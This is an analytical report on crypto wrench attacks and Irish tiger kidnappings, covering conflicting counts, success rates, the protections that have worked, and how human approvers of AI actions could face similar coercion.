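CertiK found 19 attacks outside France, but it may have missed a larger share of the attacks in other countries. It says European cases are easier to verify because they get a lot of press coverage and often produce court documents. Elsewhere, police may record an attack as an ordinary robbery without noting that the robbers wanted cryptocurrency. France does seem to have far more attacks than other countries, but its 63% share of CertiK's total partly reflects the greater attention that attacks there receive.

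Counts of each type of attack are less reliable than the totals. CertiK counted 20 home invasions and 16 kidnappings, while Chainalysis's percentages work out to 17 home invasions and 24 kidnappings. The Block reports that about six of the 24 kidnappings would count as home invasions under other trackers' rules, which would make home invasions more common than kidnappings in both datasets. The rise in the share of home invasions also depends on the starting year. Chainalysis puts them at 37% of attacks in 2026, up from 14% in 2025, but its figure for 2023 was 26%, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

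### The French figures

French officials have published several counts, and these don't agree either. The national organized crime prosecutors recorded three cases in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to DL News' *French police record 135 crypto kidnapping cases since 2023*, and 67 in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *France Charges 88 in Crypto Wrench Attacks Including Over 10 Minors* (2026). The interior ministry's intelligence service for organized crime knew of only about thirty in 2025, according to eNCA's *France reports over 40 cryptocurrency kidnappings so far this year*. Julie Lechanteux, a member of parliament, put the number at about forty for 2024 and sixty for 2025 in a written question to the minister (*Réponses face aux chantages liés aux cryptomonnaies*).

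| Who counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime prosecutors | 18 | 67 | 47 by late April |
| Interior minister | not given | 45 (whole year or first half) | 77 by the end of June |
| Police and interior ministry intelligence service | "marginal" | about 30 | more than 40 by late April |
| Lechanteux | about 40 | about 60 | not given |
| Chainalysis | a handful in all earlier years | 19 | 30 by the end of June |
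| CertiK | not given | 10 in the first half | 33 by the end of June |

Different definitions explain some of these differences. The intelligence service was describing kidnappings and hostage-taking, while the prosecutors' total also seems to include other violent attempts at extortion. A confidential police memo used the still narrower category of organized kidnapping and listed 40 cases between July 2023 and the end of 2025 (DL News' *France crypto kidnappings linked to overseas kingpins, police say*), while the prosecutors' figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to 88. Definitions don't obviously explain why Lechanteux's figure for 2024 is more than twice the prosecutors', and the question cites no source for that figure.

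Nuñez compared the 77 attacks with 45 in 2025, but accounts of the speech differ on what period the 45 covers. Bayard (2026), in *Crypto-kidnappings : la France annonce une contre-attaque plus ambitieuse*, gives it as the total for the whole year, which would mean that attacks more than tripled, from fewer than four a month to nearly 13. CertiK gives it as the total for the first half, which would mean a 71% rise from 7.5 a month.

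The prosecutors' 67 cases for 2025 support CertiK's reading that the minister's figure of 45 covers only the first half of that year. The minister counted confinement, kidnapping, extortion and attempts at any of these, and such a broad definition should not produce an annual total much lower than the prosecutors'. But CertiK's reading leaves only about 22 cases for the second half of 2025, which would mean that attacks halved just before they surged. On balance, 45 is somewhat more likely to be the half-year figure, and a rise of 71% is the safer claim.

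The prosecutors' running total since 2023 was 135 in late April 2026. RTL has since reported a total of 147 kidnappings and attempted kidnappings. Adding the minister's 77 to the prosecutors' figures for the three previous years gives 165, another sign that the two offices are counting different things.

### Whether attacks declined in May and June

CertiK counted 35 attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 in the second. Only nine of those 17 took place in May and June, compared with 15 in the same two months of 2025. The decline may not be real, because counts for recent months are nearly always too low. Many attacks stay out of public view until investigators have finished, according to The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026).

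In the spring, CertiK had counted 34 attacks for January to April, five of them in April, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto Wrench Attacks Could Reach Record High in 2026, CertiK Projects* (2026). By July, it had raised its count for the same four months to 43, with eight in April. If the figures for May and June grow by the same percentage as April's did, their total will rise from nine to about 14, and the decline from the previous year will almost disappear.

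The French official figures don't show a decline. Prosecutors had counted 47 cases by late April, and the minister reported 77 by the end of June. That would mean about 30 cases in two months, a faster rate than before. The comparison is weak because the two offices probably use different definitions, but it is another reason to doubt that the arrests of early 2026 had reduced the number of attacks by summer.

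The increase is clearer over a longer period. Ordekian and colleagues found 105 attacks in the nearly nine years to October 2023. Fortune reports that CertiK counted 72 in 2025 alone, 75% more than in 2024. Doubling CertiK's half-year figure gives about 100 for 2026, though CertiK warns that this is not a forecast.

None of these figures measures an individual holder's risk, which would require dividing the number of attacks by the number of holders or by the value of their holdings. Many more people own cryptocurrency now than in 2014, so the average holder's risk has grown more slowly than the number of attacks and may have fallen in some countries. Reliable counts of holders are hard to get because people who keep their own keys don't appear on any exchange's customer list. In France, however, attacks have risen too quickly for growth in the number of holders to be the main reason.

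### Money stolen and money demanded

According to Chainalysis, attackers stole more than $30 million in the first half of 2026. CertiK recorded about $124 million in exposure for the same period, a figure that includes money attackers demanded but never received and money the authorities froze or recovered.

These measures can differ widely. For the Malaysian kidnapping of April 2026, a table of losses could list the $10 million demanded, the $3 million paid or the $540,000 never recovered.

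Chainalysis also publishes a broader total that includes unpaid ransoms, blocked transfers and recovered funds. That total was $107 million for the first half of 2026, reasonably close to CertiK's figure, so the two firms seem to agree about the size of the problem when they measure roughly the same thing.

CertiK and Chainalysis disagree about the trend. CertiK reports that exposure rose 11.8-fold from $10.5 million in the first half of 2025. Chainalysis's broader total was $316 million in 2024 and $180 million in 2025, so the first half of 2026 was somewhat ahead of 2025's pace and well behind 2024's.

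CertiK's starting figure is probably the problem. Newspapers reported ransom demands totalling at least €15 million for David Balland and the entrepreneur's father in Paris, both in the first half of 2025. If those reports are right, CertiK's figure can't include both demands in full. CertiK may have changed its method. Its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* gave "confirmed financial losses" of $40.9 million for 2025, a much stricter measure than exposure. Comparing confirmed losses in one year with ransom demands in the next would show an enormous rise even if the attacks themselves had not changed.

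Both firms sell services to people worried about these crimes. CertiK's report ends by advertising a security service for high-risk executives, and Chainalysis sells cryptocurrency tracing. This commercial interest hasn't obviously inflated their counts of attacks, which are far below the French government's, but it may have influenced which figures they emphasized. CertiK put the 11.8-fold rise at the top of its report, and Chainalysis warned that 2026 was on course to beat the record $58 million stolen in 2025, although that projection may depend heavily on a single theft.

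### How often attackers get paid

Ordekian and colleagues knew the outcome of 99 of the 105 attacks they studied, and 70 of those 99 (71%) succeeded. Depending on the outcomes of the other six, between 67% and 72% of all 105 attacks succeeded.

Chainalysis's figures begin at about the same level and then fall steeply. Attackers obtained a payment in 67% of recorded attempts in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 up to late June. The 2026 figure is based on only 46 attempts, 12 of them successful, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 16% to 40%. Even the top of that range is below the 2025 rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

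The two datasets aren't strictly comparable, because Chainalysis counted an attack as successful if a payment was made, while Ordekian and colleagues usually counted it as successful if the attackers got a key or a device. Neither measure depends on whether the attackers kept the money.

**Less careful attackers.** Chainalysis blames the more indiscriminate attacks in France, and several cases there fit. In April 2026, five people looking for a cryptocurrency investor in Anglet, in southwest France, left with jewelry, computers and phones. A senior police official told reporters that they had apparently got the wrong target, and that crews sometimes learn the target's name only at the last moment, eNCA reports, which leaves them no time to check it. In another French case, police arrested a 17-year-old suspect who was at home playing video games a few days after a kidnapping, and caught two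 alleged accomplices trying to board a bus to Spain.

If France is the cause of the fall in the success rate, attackers elsewhere should still be succeeding about as often as they did in 2025. Sixteen of the 46 attempts Chainalysis recorded took place outside France. At the 2025 rate, about eight of those would have succeeded, leaving four successes in 30 French attempts, or 13%. If the rate fell equally everywhere, about eight of the French attempts would have succeeded. Chainalysis must have the data to tell which happened, but the published figures don't break down success by country.

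Successful attacks may have become rarer as well as a smaller share of the total. Twelve successes in six months is a rate of 24 a year, compared with roughly 35 in 2025 if Chainalysis recorded about as many attacks that year as CertiK did. An influx of careless attackers wouldn't explain this drop unless the careful ones had stopped, because the newcomers would have added failures and left the number of successes about the same.

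Some potential victims are spending more on protection. Insurance Journal's *Crypto Crime Escalates With Kidnappings, Cons and Human Coercion* (2026) reports that the exchange Gemini agreed to pay $400,000 a month plus expenses, up to $1 million in the first year, to protect its founders, the Winklevoss brothers, and their relatives. According to the same article, large exchanges are buying this kind of protection for a small group of key people. It can do little for a retired parent or a former cryptocurrency professional in a small town. By the end of June, 724 people in the French cryptocurrency industry had registered for priority help from the police, only 11% more than before.

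Cheaper precautions may have become more common, such as keeping most of one's coins where a single person can't move them quickly. No tracker records which victims had taken such precautions, so their outcomes can't be compared with those of other victims. Defences may have stopped some of the 34 failed attempts, but there is little evidence that enough holders improved theirs in two years to explain a fall from 67% to 26%.

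More reporting of failed attacks would lower the recorded success rate even if attackers succeeded as often as before. A failed attack on an unknown family might not have made the news in 2023, but by 2026 French journalists and police were looking for such cases. Victims who had paid still had the same reasons to keep quiet.

Chainalysis recorded about two successful attacks for every failed one in 2024, and nearly three failed attacks for every successful one in 2026. If the real success rate stayed the same, the chance of a failed attack being recorded must have risen almost sixfold relative to that of a successful one. A change that large seems unlikely, so better recording of failures probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but a twofold or threefold change is easy to believe in a country where the number of known cases went from a handful to dozens.

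Policing has probably added to this effect. According to Bayard, Nuñez said the authorities had made some of their 200 or so arrests before any attack took place. Without those arrests, a gang might have given up on its own and nobody would have known about the plan. If officials count each plot they stop as an attempt, better police work will produce more recorded failures.

Careless attackers and fuller reporting probably explain most of the fall between them. The two causes are hard to separate because either would produce a surge in recorded failed attacks in France. The recorded rate of 26% is therefore a poor guide to how an attack would turn out for a holder whom a competent gang had correctly identified.

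### What an average attack brings in

The $30 million averages about $650,000 across the 46 attempts, or $2.5 million across the 12 that succeeded. Neither average describes a typical attack.

If Chainalysis included the $24 million theft from "Sillytuna", the other 45 attempts brought in about $6 million in total. That is an average of about $130,000 per attempt, or about $550,000 for each of the 11 that succeeded.

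The couple near Paris, the family in northwest France and the family of the man kidnapped in Malaysia paid about $4.8 million between them. If all three payments are in the total, they make up most of the remainder, and the other eight successes brought in little more than $1.2 million, or about $150,000 each. The attack near Lens in September falls outside the period, but the €40,000 that RTL reports it brought in looks much more like an ordinary result than $2.5 million does.

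This also weakens the claim that 2026 was on course for a record. Excluding the largest theft, attackers stole about $6 million in six months, compared with $58 million in all of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 total probably includes some very large thefts too, but it shows that one large theft can determine whether a year's losses appear to rise to a record or fall sharply.

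### Whether an attack pays

The expected gain from an attack, in money, is the chance of success multiplied by the sum the attackers keep, minus their costs and the expected punishment:

*E* = *pK* − *C* − *qS*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *K* is the sum kept after a success, *C* is the cost of preparing and carrying out the attack, *q* is the chance of punishment and *S* is the financial loss that the attackers would consider as bad as the punishment.

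Based on Chainalysis's figures, attackers' expected gain (*pK*) is 0.26 × $2.5 million, or about $650,000, if they keep everything they take. Leaving out the largest theft reduces it to about $130,000. The real value must be lower, because attackers lose money to freezing, seizure and laundering. The Malaysian kidnappers kept at most 18% of the ransom, and Balland's kidnappers kept even less. Others, such as the attackers near Paris, may have kept nearly everything. Nobody has published the average share that attackers keep, so *K* remains unknown even where the sum stolen is public.

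Organizers of these attacks have to pay for information, transport and people, but published cases include hardly any prices. One of the few is the €800 reportedly paid for an attack on a French prison officer, which was unrelated to cryptocurrency.

**The punishment.** The 12 cases in which French prosecutors had brought charges by late April 2026 amount to about 9% of the 135 incidents recorded since 2023. This isn't a reliable value for *q*, because one case can cover several attacks, other prosecutors may be handling some attacks, and investigations of the most recent ones had barely begun. Many of the people charged may also be acquitted. *S* is even harder to estimate, since a teenager who doesn't expect to be caught may give little thought to a 20-year sentence.

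The payoff also varies between members of a gang. If seven people, the average number charged in each French case, shared $130,000 equally, each could expect less than $19,000, before costs, for risking many years in prison. That is a bad deal, but a crew hired for a fixed fee may care little about the success rate, and an organizer who takes most of the money and little of the risk could profit from attacks that leave the gang as a whole worse off.

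Organizers don't know the true values either, and rely on what they have heard. A $24 million theft gets far more attention than 34 attempts that brought in nothing. Organizers who judge by the headlines will overestimate both *p* and *K*, and may keep attacking people long after it stops being profitable.

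## What made attacks fail

Chainalysis counted 34 failed attempts in the first half of 2026 but published no breakdown of the reasons. Ordekian and colleagues found 29 failures in their sample. Typically the wallet was empty, the victim gave a false key or password, or the victim refused. Police intervened in some attacks, and exchanges stopped the transfer in two. The researchers give no counts for the other reasons.

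They also omit what happened to the victims who refused, and whether any of the six people murdered had refused first. Refusal sometimes works, but nobody has published figures that show how dangerous it is.

An attack counts as a failure if the attackers don't get the money, even if the victims suffer badly. Under a broader definition that includes money frozen after payment, the recorded cases look like this:

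| What kept the money from the attackers | Case | What happened to the victims |
|---|---|---|
| The family had nothing to give | January 2026 | Three men tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours |
| An exchange delayed the transfer | Two attacks before November 2023 | Attackers forced them to start a transfer |
| Passers-by called the police | Cabra, Dublin | A gang held a bank employee's boyfriend |
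| The bank and police followed an agreed procedure | Kilkenny, November 2009 | Gunmen held a family, with no physical injuries |
| Investigators had the ransom frozen | Balland, January 2025 | A gang held a couple and cut off a finger |
| Authorities froze and recovered most of the ransom | Malaysia, April 2026 | Kidnappers held a man for four days |

Victims fared best when attackers failed to get inside. In March 2026, a holder in the Essonne surprised two masked people before they got in. A month earlier, police had arrested three suspects after a failed home invasion targeting the head of Binance France, according to The Block.

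In the Cabra case, a gang phoned a bank employee at work, told her it was holding her boyfriend and ordered her to leave money near a railway line. Members of the public saw her drop the bag and called the police, who found about €370,000 in it and arrested a man, as The Irish Times' *Man held over Dublin tiger robbery* reports. The police were lucky, since a similar tip from shoppers in an earlier Belfast case reached police minutes too late.

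### The Irish protocols

Irish banks and the Garda already had protocols for tiger kidnappings when a gang robbed the Bank of Ireland in Dublin in February 2009. The police keep the details secret, but politicians have described the outline. Crisis management teams handle each incident, and a minister told the Oireachtas in 2010 that their main aim is to get the hostages back safely, and then to make arrests. An opposition member told the Oireachtas in November 2009 that when an employee comes in to withdraw money for kidnappers, the duty manager is expected to call the police. According to The Irish Times' *Ahern seeks tiger robbery report*, the bank should do this before it lets anyone leave with the cash.

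The protocols therefore make the bank responsible for calling the police, rather than the coerced employee, who may be carrying a phone that the gang supplied. But the bank can only call if the employee tells someone or a colleague notices something wrong.

In the February 2009 Bank of Ireland robbery, several of the employee's colleagues knew what was happening, but the police were told too late. Dermot Ahern, then justice minister, criticized the bank for not informing them until the employee had driven away with the money. Doyle, in *Banks pledge review of security*, reports that the bank called at least ten minutes after he left, when he would have been almost at the station where the gang was waiting. Synnott reports that the police learned of it even later, from the employee himself. Either way, they could not have followed him from the bank. According to The Independent, Ahern said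 that an earlier call would have let the police set up checkpoints, and he was shocked that the gang had managed the robbery by targeting one man.

The banks agreed to review their procedures and report back to the police, The Irish Times reported in March. But in a later kidnapping, more than two hours still seem to have passed before Bank of Ireland officials told the police, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ahern ‘concerned’ over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*. When another of the bank's employees had to leave about €300,000 for a gang that year, a spokesman would not say whether staff had followed the protocols (The Irish Times' *Third kidnapping this year involving B of I staff*).

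On 3 November 2009, a gang held the family of a Bank of Ireland official in Kilkenny and sent him to his branch. A response team handled the incident under the protocols. An Garda Síochána (2009) announced that afternoon that nobody had been physically injured and no money had changed hands. According to The Irish Times' *Hostage-raids timeline*, however, the official had taken some money out of the bank before the robbery failed, and a court later sentenced one man to ten years in prison.

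Two days after that raid, the banks agreed to limit how much cash an employee could reach. The Irish Times' *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed* reports the hope that this would help employees act "dispassionately" when a gang was holding hostages. That seems unlikely, since an employee fears for their family however much is in the safe. The limit is more useful as a cap on what the gang can take, and it leaves the employee something to hand over, which may be safer than telling the gang there is nothing.

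### Whether to call the police

Ahern told the Oireachtas that month that tiger kidnapping attempts would stop only if they were made to fail. A police source quoted by The Irish Times said that when one gang gets away with money, others tend to attempt the same.

Most people would not accept this argument if their own children were the hostages. If the alarm goes wrong, today's hostages suffer, while the benefit goes to employees whom some other gang would have attacked next year. Ahern therefore also argued that calling the police is in the hostages' own interest, because a family that keeps quiet is relying entirely on the gang to keep its word.

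Larry Broderick, general secretary of the Irish Bank Officials' Association, disagreed. A gang had taken an AIB employee's housemate hostage, and the employee had handed over more than €200,000 without the bank first alerting the police. The Irish Times' *IBOA defends bank staff* reports that Broderick called it "intolerable" to expect someone under such a threat to take further risks. He distinguished a threatened employee's decisions from other procedures for flagging unusual withdrawals, and didn't oppose every kind of alarm. He also supported looking at how much cash branches keep available, according to Cassidy's *Need to look at cash availability in banks*.

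The two men were partly talking about different people, since Ahern wanted the bank to call the police and Broderick objected to blaming the employee for not calling. An automatic check on large withdrawals would satisfy both, provided the police could respond without the gang noticing.

The record doesn't show which course is safer for the hostages. The Kilkenny family was physically unharmed after the bank involved the police, and the AIB employee's housemate was freed in a case where the bank did not involve them. In most of the published Irish cases, the hostages survived either way. Testing Ahern's claim would require comparing injuries in raids with and without an early alert, and the police have never published such a comparison. In Oireachtas' *Crime Levels* (2010), the minister said experience had proved that following the protocols gave the police a great advantage, but he offered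 no figures.

The argument about deterrence is stronger, because gangs respond to what other gangs earn. But the protocols put the hostages first, so the police may have to let the money go even when they know about the robbery in time. An early call mainly lets them watch the handover and make arrests afterwards.

Broderick's union had earlier given its 20,000 members different advice, to think carefully before agreeing to become key holders, according to BreakingNews.ie. That is sensible for each member, but if many followed it, fewer people would hold keys and a gang could identify them more easily.

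### Whether the protocols reduced tiger kidnappings

Tiger kidnappings did become rarer in Ireland. In November 2013 the justice minister gave the Oireachtas (2013) these police figures for staff of companies that had signed up to the protocols:

| 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013, to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

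The later table's figures add up to 18 for 2005 to 2009, compared with the 13 a minister reported in June 2010, even though the table covers only companies in the protocols. The police also revised the 2006 and 2007 figures in October 2010. Small differences between years therefore mean little, but a recount of that size would not explain the drop from seven cases in 2011 to one in 2012.

The two years after the measures of November 2009 had the most cases in the table, and cases fell only in the third year, which makes it harder to credit the measures with the fall. The delay may be because the banks were slow to put the limits into practice. O'Keeffe, in *AIB to beef up cash security after repeated garda warnings*, reports that AIB moved to stop security guards from having access to cash delivered to its machines only after the police had pressed it repeatedly. Gangs may also have needed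 several disappointing raids to learn that there was less to take.

Some gangs seem to have looked for other employees with access to cash. In January 2010, two months after the banks agreed to the limits, armed men held the family of a man who worked for a security company. He went to a Dublin bank where a van was making a delivery, took cash from the van and left it where the gang told him to, according to Garda Síochána's *Robbery and abduction at Irishtown, Dublin on the 4/1/10* (2010). If a gang moved on to a business outside the protocols, the minister's table would not have included its later attacks.

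Tiger kidnapping may have spread in the Republic because other robberies had become harder. Lally's *Staff with access to cash can improve their security* describes how better security at branches led robbers to target cash vans, and how a police operation against van robberies then led them to target the families of key holders. A fall in one kind of robbery is therefore weak evidence that robbers have given up.

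The other main explanation is that there was less cash to steal. Denmark had 221 bank robberies in 2000, one in 2021 and none in 2022. *There wasn't a single bank robbery in Denmark last year* (Ziady, 2023) attributes the decline to reduced use of cash as well as better security. The same may have happened in Ireland, but such a change is gradual and doesn't explain a sudden fall between 2011 and 2012. Arrests might explain it if one or two gangs had been responsible for most of the raids.

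The sums stolen in the best-known cases suggest that the limits on cash helped. The Dublin gang took more than €7 million in February 2009. After the new measures, the raids that The Irish Times lists took €170,000 from a cash depot in 2010 and about €80,000 from a post office in 2014. Two raids on different kinds of business prove very little, but the smaller sums are what one would expect if employees could no longer get at millions. The protocols probably helped make the crime less profitable, but there is not enough evidence that they caused most of the fall in the number of attacks.

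### A second person nearby and a second person elsewhere

Limiting cash reduces how much one employee can hand over. Dual control is meant to stop an employee from handing it over alone, but it failed at the Northern Bank, where the gang coerced both officials. According to IFSEC Insider, case studies show that dual control on a single site deters other crimes but is less effective against tiger kidnapping.

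A coerced employee can persuade nearby colleagues, as in Dublin, or mislead them, as the assistant manager in Belfast did when he sent staff home early. Two people who work together are also easy to identify together, so a large enough gang can seize both.

IFSEC Insider prefers to have a second person at another site make the decision, with an agreed duress signal. That person can judge whether the request follows the rules without seeing a desperate colleague or a photograph. They can also call the police without anyone near the vault noticing. The employee can truthfully tell the gang that someone else makes the decision.

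The article also advises that contract guards should report to a manager at their own company rather than to the site manager. A site manager whose family is in danger then can't simply order them to help.

Distance doesn't remove the pressure completely. The employee can plead over the telephone, and the person at the other end may give in once they understand that refusing could get someone killed. A gang that learns who is on duty at the remote site can attack there too. After a duress signal, refusing the request protects the money but may tell the gang that somebody has raised the alarm. Approving it while alerting the police protects the hostages better but may lose the money.

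The article gives no success rates for either arrangement, but its case for preferring remote control is convincing, because relying on a remote colleague avoids the weaknesses that the Belfast and Dublin gangs exploited.

CertiK likewise recommends that cryptocurrency be controlled by several signers in different places, none of whom can move everything alone. Ordekian and colleagues add that a wallet with several signers makes a victim's claim that they can't transfer the money more believable. Such a wallet is also harder to set up, and its owner is more likely to lose access by mistake. Neither source compares victims who had this protection with victims who didn't.

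### Delay

A delay helps if it gives somebody time to stop the transfer. In the two attacks that exchanges stopped, the attackers had already forced the victims to start the payments. The exchanges held the payments for 24 hours, which allowed the victims to report them, and the attackers never received the full amount. Ordekian and colleagues note that some exchanges delay large transfers to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, but that this isn't standard practice.

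The 24-hour delay worked because the victims were free to contact the exchange before it ended. If the attackers had known about the delay, they might have held the victims until it was over or taken hostages with them, as the attackers in the Yonne did.

During a long delay, attackers have to guard and feed their captives and stay hidden, and every message they send gives the police something to trace. More than 200 officers took part in the Balland operation, which nobody could have organized in the 40 minutes that the attack near Le Mans lasted. But a delay also keeps hostages captive for extra hours or days, and attackers who grow impatient may hurt them. A delay helps the victim only if it deters the attack or leads to a rescue.

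A delay also hinders a gang more if it begins only when someone requests the money, because the gang can't use up the waiting time before the robbery. IFSEC Insider lists both time locks and on-site dual control as weak protection against tiger kidnapping. A lock that opens at a set hour every morning does little to hinder a gang that already plans to hold the family overnight.

The victim may not dare to cancel a transfer even after the attackers have left, since they know where the victim lives and can come back. CertiK therefore recommends emergency freezes that don't depend on the threatened person alone. If a colleague or the exchange can also cancel the payment, threatening the victim isn't enough to prevent it from being cancelled.

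### Freezing the money after payment

Unlike most delays, a freeze on the coins can take effect after the kidnappers have released their hostage, as it did in Malaysia. Few other arrangements let a family meet the kidnappers' demands and still recover most of its money. But if investigators freeze the coins while the gang still has a hostage, the gang may conclude that the family has cheated it.

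Recoveries may become less common as gangs learn to avoid coins that somebody can block, even if investigators get faster.

### When the attackers don't believe the victim

Most of these protections deter an attack only if the attackers know about them beforehand and believe in them. Otherwise the attackers demand money that the victim can't hand over. The protection may save the money, but the victim is then at the mercy of people who may think the victim is lying.

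The men who tortured the 74-year-old took 16 hours to accept that they were wrong about his son. Bank robbers make similar assumptions. A judgment published by BAILII, an online library of court decisions, describes a gang that held a Dublin banker's wife and children and told him it knew about a "secret room" full of cash at his bank. If the room had not existed, he would have had to convince the armed men of that while they held his family.

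Technical proof that a wallet is empty doesn't necessarily protect its owner. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet software could produce a false proof for the victim to show an attacker. The first few attackers might believe it. But once criminals know that false proofs exist, they have less reason to believe a genuine one, and someone whose wallet really is empty would be in more danger than before.

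A bank can solve much of this problem by publicizing its security. It can post a notice that staff can't open the safe, and it can tell newspapers that it has limited staff access to cash, as Irish banks did in 2009. A private holder who announces that their coins need three signatures also reveals that they own coins worth protecting. Eight of the ten people Ordekian and colleagues interviewed recommended keeping a low profile, which is difficult while publicizing one's security.

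Even when a protection is well advertised, the people carrying out the attack may not know about it. Some French crews learn the target's name only at the last moment, so only the organizer could have been deterred. The organizer isn't there when the plan fails, and the crew has to choose between leaving with nothing and using more violence.

The objection doesn't show that holders would be safer without protection, because someone who can transfer everything at once is the most profitable person to attack. If enough holders adopted delays and shared control, organizers might come to expect little from any of them. But the people attacked before organizers learned this would suffer for other holders' benefit, just as hostages might under Ahern's policy. CertiK recommends keeping only a small amount in an everyday wallet, which leaves the holder something to give, though attackers might not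 accept it if they expected more.

### French protective measures in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the French interior ministry offered people in the cryptocurrency industry priority access to the police emergency line, home security checks and briefings from elite police units. According to Bayard, the government announced a more ambitious plan in the summer of 2026, based on intelligence, a network of experts and better coordination between police forces.

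Attacks increased sharply after the first set of measures, but they might have increased even more without them. The measures also reached only a small part of the population at risk, with 724 people registered for priority help by the end of June 2026. The government could compare how often attacks succeeded against registered and unregistered people, but it has published no such figures.

Priority access to the police helps only if somebody can call. Attackers often take their victims' phones, so it should help most while the attackers are still outside, or when they demand a ransom from someone who is free. The Essonne case shows the value of a quick response, since the investigation led to the suspected organizers in prison, according to Loupia. It is unclear from published accounts whether the holder had registered for help. After the attack near Le Mans, by contrast, police took more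 than ten months to detain the seven suspects.

There is some evidence that large police operations briefly reduce attacks. CertiK's *2026 Wrench Attacks Overview* (2026) recorded 13 attacks worldwide in January, five in February and ten in March. It attributes the February dip to police operations across Europe in late January. CertiK's later count of 15, seven and 13 shows the same dip. But February 2025 had six attacks with no such explanation, and January 2026 may have been an unusually bad month. If the operations caused the dip, their effect wore off within weeks.

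## How people who approve AI actions compare with bank staff and key holders

The protections that worked best against tiger kidnappings and wrench attacks prevented one person under threat from making the decision alone. Companies and governments are now having individuals decide what AI systems may do. The rules that create these roles mainly address the risk that the system is wrong or harmful, but they also determine how useful it would be to threaten the person in the role.

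### Who approves what in 2026

The most common approver is probably an office employee. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, can prepare a payment or a change to a computer system and then wait for somebody to confirm it. The employer decides who confirms and which actions need confirmation, and few employers publish these arrangements. AI companies have described some of their own. The public history of the safety policy at Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, includes plans from October 2024 for mandatory review of code for live systems and an employee's approval before anyone gets access to a model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model if they have the right computers.

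Senior company officials decide whether to develop and release AI models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and on any plans that follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must also approve only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems create much of the danger anyway.

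OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to one person, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision afterwards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with Californian and European law, points to the same arrangements.

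The European Union's AI Act will require two people to agree in one narrow field, remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both can come from the same organization, and one can be the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage from the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. European or national law can drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. These are probably the fields with the most use for such systems.

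Nobody holds this power under the Act yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for this group of systems to 2 December 2027, a date confirmed in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

When the rule does apply, it will protect better against a forced confirmation than against a forced refusal. Someone who wants a false match confirmed has to influence two people, but a fugitive who wants a true match ignored may need only one of them to say no. If an action needs approval from *m* of *n* people, an attacker has to control *n* − *m* + 1 of them to block it. That is one person when both of two must agree, unless the organization can ask a third.

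In the armed forces, the approvers are commanders, operators and the officials who review new weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires senior approval for some of them. According to the department's summary, autonomous weapons must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require someone to confirm each strike.

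The wording may also be out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so a new version was due in early September. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked what would reduce the risks if the update limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. A Senate committee had just endorsed a bill that would legally require human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill doesn't define what that judgment would involve.

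### What exposed bank staff and key holders to attack

Seven properties recur in the robberies and wrench attacks:

1. One person is enough. The couple in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt could pay without asking anyone, whereas the Belfast gang needed two key holders and had to take over two homes.
2. Attackers can identify that person. The Northern Bank's key holders were on a rota pinned to a wall, and many victims of wrench attacks were cryptocurrency professionals or public figures.
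3. Attackers can reach the person's relatives. Tiger kidnappers depend on this, and wrench attackers increasingly use it too.
4. The action is quick. The attackers in the Yonne could not get their money on the spot because the transfer took seven days.
5. Nobody can undo it. Balland's kidnappers lost most of their ransom because it was in a currency that its issuer could freeze.
6. The result is worth something to the attackers. In nearly all the recorded cases, this meant money.
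7. Colleagues would not notice. A guard in Belfast watched on camera as two employees emptied the vault, and saw nothing unusual.

In the formula for an attack's expected gain, value and permanence determine how much the attackers keep. The other properties mostly affect their chance of success and their costs. Value differs from the other properties because without it, attackers have no reason to attack even the easiest target.

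These properties come from cases where people were attacked. Nobody has compared the victims with key holders who weren't attacked, so some properties may be common among victims only because they are common among all key holders. Having relatives, for example, can't explain why a gang chose one bank employee over another, because almost everyone has them. The evidence is better for speed and permanence, because some attackers ended up with less money when transfers were delayed or ransoms were frozen.

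### A finance employee who confirms an agent's transfers

At a company where an AI agent reads suppliers' invoices and prepares the transfers, an employee in the finance department might confirm them. A cautious company will want a second signature on large payments, but one person can still send smaller ones. Colleagues and some suppliers will know who that person is, but strangers probably won't, so attackers would need inside information, as bank robbers did. The employee's family is as easy to reach as most people's.

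Confirming a payment takes seconds, and many employees can do it from home. This makes the crime much simpler than a bank robbery, because the attackers could stay with the employee in the house until the transfer went through, as they can with a cryptocurrency holder. They wouldn't need help from anyone at the office, and a guard there would see nothing.

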